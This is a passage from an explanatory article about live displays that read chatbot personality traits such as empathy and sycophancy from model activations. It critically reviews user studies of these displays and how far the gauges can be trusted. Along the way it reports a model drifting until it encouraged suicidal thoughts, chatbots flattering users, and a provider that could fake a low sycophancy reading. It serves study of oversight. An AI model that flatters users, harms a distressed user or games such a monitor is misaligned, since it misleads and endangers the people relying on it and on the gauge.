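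Some traits are harder to capture. In the 2026 study, Karny and colleagues' first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy worked poorly, partly because the model refused some prompts and partly because the AI judge misread subtle cases. They then had the model write five answers to each question and prompt, and switched to a stronger judge.

### From activations to a reading

The behavioural score measures how far a model's current activations point along a trait vector:

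s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

Here a is the model's current activations and v is the trait vector. If a = (2, 1) and v = (3, 4), we find a · v by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results: 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The squared length of v, ‖v‖², is 3² + 4² = 25. The score is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4.

Activations that point the opposite way, (−2, −1), would score −0.4, which counts as unempathetic. Activations of (4, −3) would score zero because they are at right angles to the trait vector.

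The software takes a reading from the last token of the user's message, just before the chatbot starts to reply. The reading is therefore a forecast of the reply, and the display can update before any of the reply appears.

A raw score of 0.4 might be high for one trait and low for another. To put the traits on one scale, Karny and colleagues ran simulated conversations with system prompts that pushed each trait to its extremes. They then divided each score by the most extreme one found in the same direction, capping the result at 1. For example, if the highest raw score for empathy was 0.8, a raw score of 0.4 would become 0.5, and the display would show "empathetic" at 50 per cent.

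Here, 50 per cent means half the level that the researchers reached when they tried to make the model as empathetic as possible. It is easy to misread as the share of replies that will be empathetic, or as the chance that the chatbot will be empathetic.

### The sunburst, the drift panel and the cues

Researchers usually plot activations as heatmaps, grids of coloured cells that can be hard for newcomers to read. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy students, ten of whom were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps. The computer science students who tried ELIA gave its heatmap their lowest rating for ease of use.

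Karny and colleagues chose a circular chart called a sunburst. Its inner ring has a green section for desirable traits, a red one for potentially harmful traits and a grey one for matters of style. Each trait has a wedge that extends outwards from the ring, and longer wedges mean higher scores. Opposites such as "toxic" and "respectful" sit across from each other. Users can hover over a wedge to see the trait's definition and percentage.

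The 2026 version covers six pairs of traits: empathetic or unempathetic, toxic or respectful, sycophantic or honest, romantic or platonic, robotic or human-like, and sophisticated or simplistic. Below the sunburst, it adds a drift panel that tracks one trait at a time. Each turn of the conversation adds a dot between the two opposites, so users can see whether the trait is changing steadily, jumping or staying the same. Clicking a dot shows the sunburst for that turn and scrolls to the message that came before the change.

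Each message can move several readings at once, so a user may miss the largest change. The software therefore finds the trait that moved most, adds a note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" under the message, and makes the matching parts of the display pulse. If a user writes that they have been feeling lonely and the romantic reading jumps, the cue links the jump to that message.

### Can people predict the readings?

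In the 2025 study, 80 people recruited online each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait. Then 42 of them saw a sunburst chart for their prompt, and the rest saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could chat with the chatbot for ten minutes and revise their prompt.

Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the team could analyse. (The study had eight pairs of traits, but no prompt produced a "toxic" reading.) They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the readings indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious.

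These errors concern the level of each trait. Participants were much better at predicting the order. For all 15 traits, higher predictions tended to go with higher readings, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. The levels are hard to compare because a participant who chose 8 out of 10 probably meant "very empathetic", while a reading of 0.8 means 80 per cent of an extreme that the participant had never seen. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

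The readings themselves were also flawed. To check them, the team had Claude write system prompts at five levels of each trait and measured how well the level accounted for the score. With 1 as a perfect fit, the result was 0.73 to 0.90 for five of the traits, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination (making things up). Shorter prompts also produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. Participants seemed to overestimate how truthful their chatbots would be, but the error may have been in the hallucination score, which had the worst fit of the eight.

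People who saw the display rated its helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.1. But people with and without the display wrote the same number of prompt versions, 1.6 on average, and their finished chatbots had similar traits. Those who saw the display also felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

They did report more trust in the chatbot afterwards, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1. This difference is uncertain because trust did not rise significantly more in one group than in the other. If the display did increase trust, that would be a concern, because it hadn't improved anyone's chatbot. One participant used the display more critically. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw in the sunburst that these had little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot.

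### The 2026 trial

The second study had 246 participants from the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each chatted for ten minutes with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One version was a helpful assistant and the other a bold character willing to play any role. Nobody had a display in the first session. In the second session, Karny and colleagues randomly divided the participants into three groups.

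| Group | People | What they saw beside the second chat |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 81 | Definitions of the traits |
| Static display | 85 | A sunburst calculated once, from the system prompt |
| Live display | 80 | A sunburst that changed after every message, with the drift panel and cues |

In both sessions, participants read the system prompt and rated the six pairs of traits from −10 to +10, then rated them again after the chat. The team converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with the behavioural scores:

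calibration error = √[ ((rating₁ − score₁)² + … + (rating₆ − score₆)²) ÷ 6 ]

Someone who is off by 0.5 on all six traits has an error of 0.5. Being off by 1.2 on one trait and exactly right on the other five gives about the same error, because squaring gives large misses more weight.

The main measure was each trait's average score over the whole conversation. The team also compared ratings with the initial score, which came from the system prompt alone, and with the final score.

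| Average error in the first session, with no display | Assistant | Role-play character |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, compared with initial scores | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| After the chat, compared with initial scores | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| After the chat, compared with average scores | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After the chat, compared with final scores | 0.70 | 0.73 |

These are large errors on a scale only 2 points wide, and ten minutes of conversation did not reduce them. If every score were 0.4 from the midpoint, a person who marked zero for everything would have an error of 0.4. People may have done worse than that simply by marking the ends of the scale too often.

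In the second session, people with either display had lower errors than people without one, by 0.36 standard deviations on the main measure (d = −0.36). If errors follow a bell curve, a random person with a display would have a lower error than a random person without one about 60 per cent of the time. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations lower with the live display than with the static one. Most of the benefit came with the role-play character, whose traits varied more.

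Combined, the two results suggest that the live display reduced error by roughly 0.5 standard deviations compared with no display, and the static one by roughly 0.2. With groups of this size, a reduction of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, both displays led to an improvement, but on the main measure the evidence is much stronger for the live one.

People without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust in it rose by 0.27 points. Neither display group showed an increase in predictive confidence. Karny and colleagues suggest that the displays temper overconfidence. But the rise in predictive confidence only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and a significant change in one group and none in another doesn't establish that the groups differ.

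The team assigned displays at random, and everyone chatted for the same time, so extra time can't explain the gain, though it might in the admissions experiment. However, the team did not register its predictions in advance, so no one outside it can confirm which comparison was originally the main one. This matters because the live display's advantage over the static one was significant only against the average scores, not against the initial or final ones.

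### Did users learn about the chatbot or the gauge?

In this trial, participants with a display may have done better because it showed them behavioural scores, and the team then marked their ratings against behavioural scores. No one checked the ratings against the chatbot's replies. In the admissions experiment, people also did somewhat better on a quiz after seeing an algorithm's inner workings, but there the right answers were the algorithm's actual decisions.

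The problem is greatest for the ratings made before the chat, when people with a display had the sunburst chart next to the rating form. These ratings showed the largest gain, 0.49 standard deviations, but Karny and colleagues treat them mainly as a check that people could read the chart.

For the ratings after the chat, the team replies that people could not simply copy the answer, because the live sunburst shows one turn at a time and rating the whole conversation requires combining many turns. One result supports this. If people with the live display had just copied its last reading, their advantage over the static group should have been clearest when the team compared ratings with final scores, but the two groups did not differ significantly on that measure.

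The reply has two weaknesses. It assumes participants were told to judge the entire conversation, but the form only asked them to "rate the activation level" of each trait, and the paper notes elsewhere that they were not asked about any particular part of the conversation. The drift panel also makes an average fairly easy to estimate, since a user can click on each trait and see where most of the dots lie. Combining readings takes more effort than copying one, but the user is still learning what the gauge did.

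A display could also lower the error by making people more cautious. Someone who has seen mostly moderate readings may stop giving ratings of 9 or 10, which would bring their answers closer to the scores even if they had learned nothing about which traits were high or low. A lower average error therefore doesn't by itself show that people have a better mental model.

A stronger test would remove the display after the chat and have participants predict the chatbot's replies to new messages, or choose which of two replies it gave. If people who had used the display did better than those who had not, they would have learned something about the chatbot that they could use without the display.

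### A kind chatbot with a low empathy score

One participant in the live group asked the role-play character for advice on making friends and finding work as an audiobook narrator. They described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, +1, but the chatbot's empathy score was below zero on every turn and averaged −0.38. That difference alone would give an error of 0.56, even if the participant's other ratings were all perfect.

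One participant in the study by Karny and colleagues looked at the display but decided to ignore it, explaining that they could read the replies and judge for themselves. The researchers count this as poor calibration, although they say the replies looked supportive on the surface. The display's reading could equally have been wrong.

The authors think activations can reveal a disposition that doesn't show in the text. They give the example of a model that gives in to a user's bias and becomes less accurate, with no sign of this in its wording. Such hidden dispositions would be the best reason to have a display, since users can't find them by reading. But a hidden lack of empathy would probably show up somewhere, perhaps in a later reply or in response to a more emotional message, and the paper reports no such sign for this conversation.

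The way the team built the vector suggests a simpler explanation. The unempathetic system prompt told the model to focus only on facts, so practical advice may lower the empathy score however kindly the chatbot words it. Two other cases fit this explanation. One participant's chatbot went from slightly empathetic (0.08) to clearly unempathetic (−0.65) when the conversation turned to retirement accounts. Another participant asked about national politics and their own savings, and the score averaged −0.46. The authors present this second case as a success because the participant watched the live display and changed their rating from +0.4 to −0.4, but the participant may have learned that the score falls when the subject is money.

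The retirement-account case also provides evidence for the measure. That participant saw only the static sunburst, which was out of date and still showed the chatbot as mildly empathetic. They found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The live score, based on the chatbot's activations, averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns, much closer to the participant's rating than the static display was.

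Four hand-picked cases can't show how often the scores match what people see. Independent readers could measure this by rating the empathy of the replies in all 492 conversations (two per participant) without knowing the scores. If they agreed with the participant who found the chatbot kind, the display would have been misleading people about what it was meant to reveal.

### How far to trust the scores

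Karny and colleagues checked their scores in a different way. They asked Claude to write system prompts for each trait at every level from 1 to 10, then calculated the model's scores under each prompt. The intended level accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation in scores for all six traits, a clear improvement on the 2025 version. Three people, one of them an author, also rated the intensity of 60 of the prompts, and their ratings were within about one point of the intended level on average.

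This shows that the scores respond to instructions. When a system prompt asks for more empathy, the empathy score rises. It doesn't show that the scores match how the chatbot's replies come across in a real conversation, where most of the change comes from what the user writes. Half of the questions in the check also came from the set the team used to build the vectors, which probably improved the fit.

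A second check used simulated messages designed to push each trait up or down. All the scores moved in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. For the assistant, messages meant to bring out empathy raised its score by 0.66, while those meant to bring out sycophancy raised its score by only 0.06. Perhaps the messages did not make the model much more sycophantic, or perhaps the gauge barely registers sycophancy. A tenant who wants to know whether the chatbot sides with whoever is asking needs the sycophancy score most.

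*PERSONA* (2026) gives better reasons to think that such directions matter. It strengthened trait vectors inside a model and had the model fill in a personality questionnaire. For every trait tested except "dependable", the matching score rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the vector. The model may already have been near its limit on "dependable".

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters; the trial's model had 8 billion. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the model's usual helpful persona. Pushing a model away from that persona made it more likely to take on other identities.

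Its position along this axis also changed during conversations. Coding and other practical tasks kept the models close to their usual persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a model drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the activations could move reduced such harmful replies. So a live reading can track drift linked to harmful replies, and it may be most useful in long, emotional conversations, which the trial's ten-minute chats could hardly reproduce.

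A vector that researchers can use to change a model's behaviour may not accurately measure the model's internal state. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tools for working with model internals, points out that some features don't lie along a straight line and that vectors are often less reliable on examples unlike those they were built from. For instance, a vector built from answers about lost jobs and other personal troubles may not measure the same thing in a conversation about a tenancy deposit.

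### Who these displays are for

Most interfaces to a model's internals serve specialists. A November 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues gives eleven examples, only three of them for lay users: TalkTuner and the two displays by Karny and colleagues. The survey shares authors with all three, so any displays for lay users that it missed are probably other researchers' work.

Several of the others are on Neuronpedia, an open-source website where people can explore and alter the internals of open models without writing code. It began partly as a game in which users wrote more than 10,000 explanations of what parts of a model respond to. Half of these scored higher than GPT-4's, but Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024 to concentrate on supporting researchers, which its *Introduction* still describes as its purpose. Anyone can use its Assistant Axis demonstration to watch a model drift from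 its usual persona, and the site now also lists a "Drift Calibrator" from the MIT Media Lab. Visitors to these pages are probably already curious about how models work, unlike most people who ask a model an everyday question.

A newcomer also has little basis for judging whether such a tool is right. In Lincroft and colleagues' workshop, some of the philosophy students declined to give an opinion of the technique they had just used, while others said they trusted it because of the people teaching them. The tenant would have only a chart of reliable-looking percentages and no teacher. A short note beside each reading could help, such as "this score tends to fall when you ask for facts".

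The housing service could build a display like this only if it had access to the model's activations, which it would have if it ran an open model itself. If the service paid to use a company's closed model, the company would have to supply the readings. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could then lower the sycophancy reading without making the chatbot less sycophantic. The tenant could still detect this by sending the carpet question twenty times as a tenant and twenty times as a landlord, and comparing the advice with the reading.
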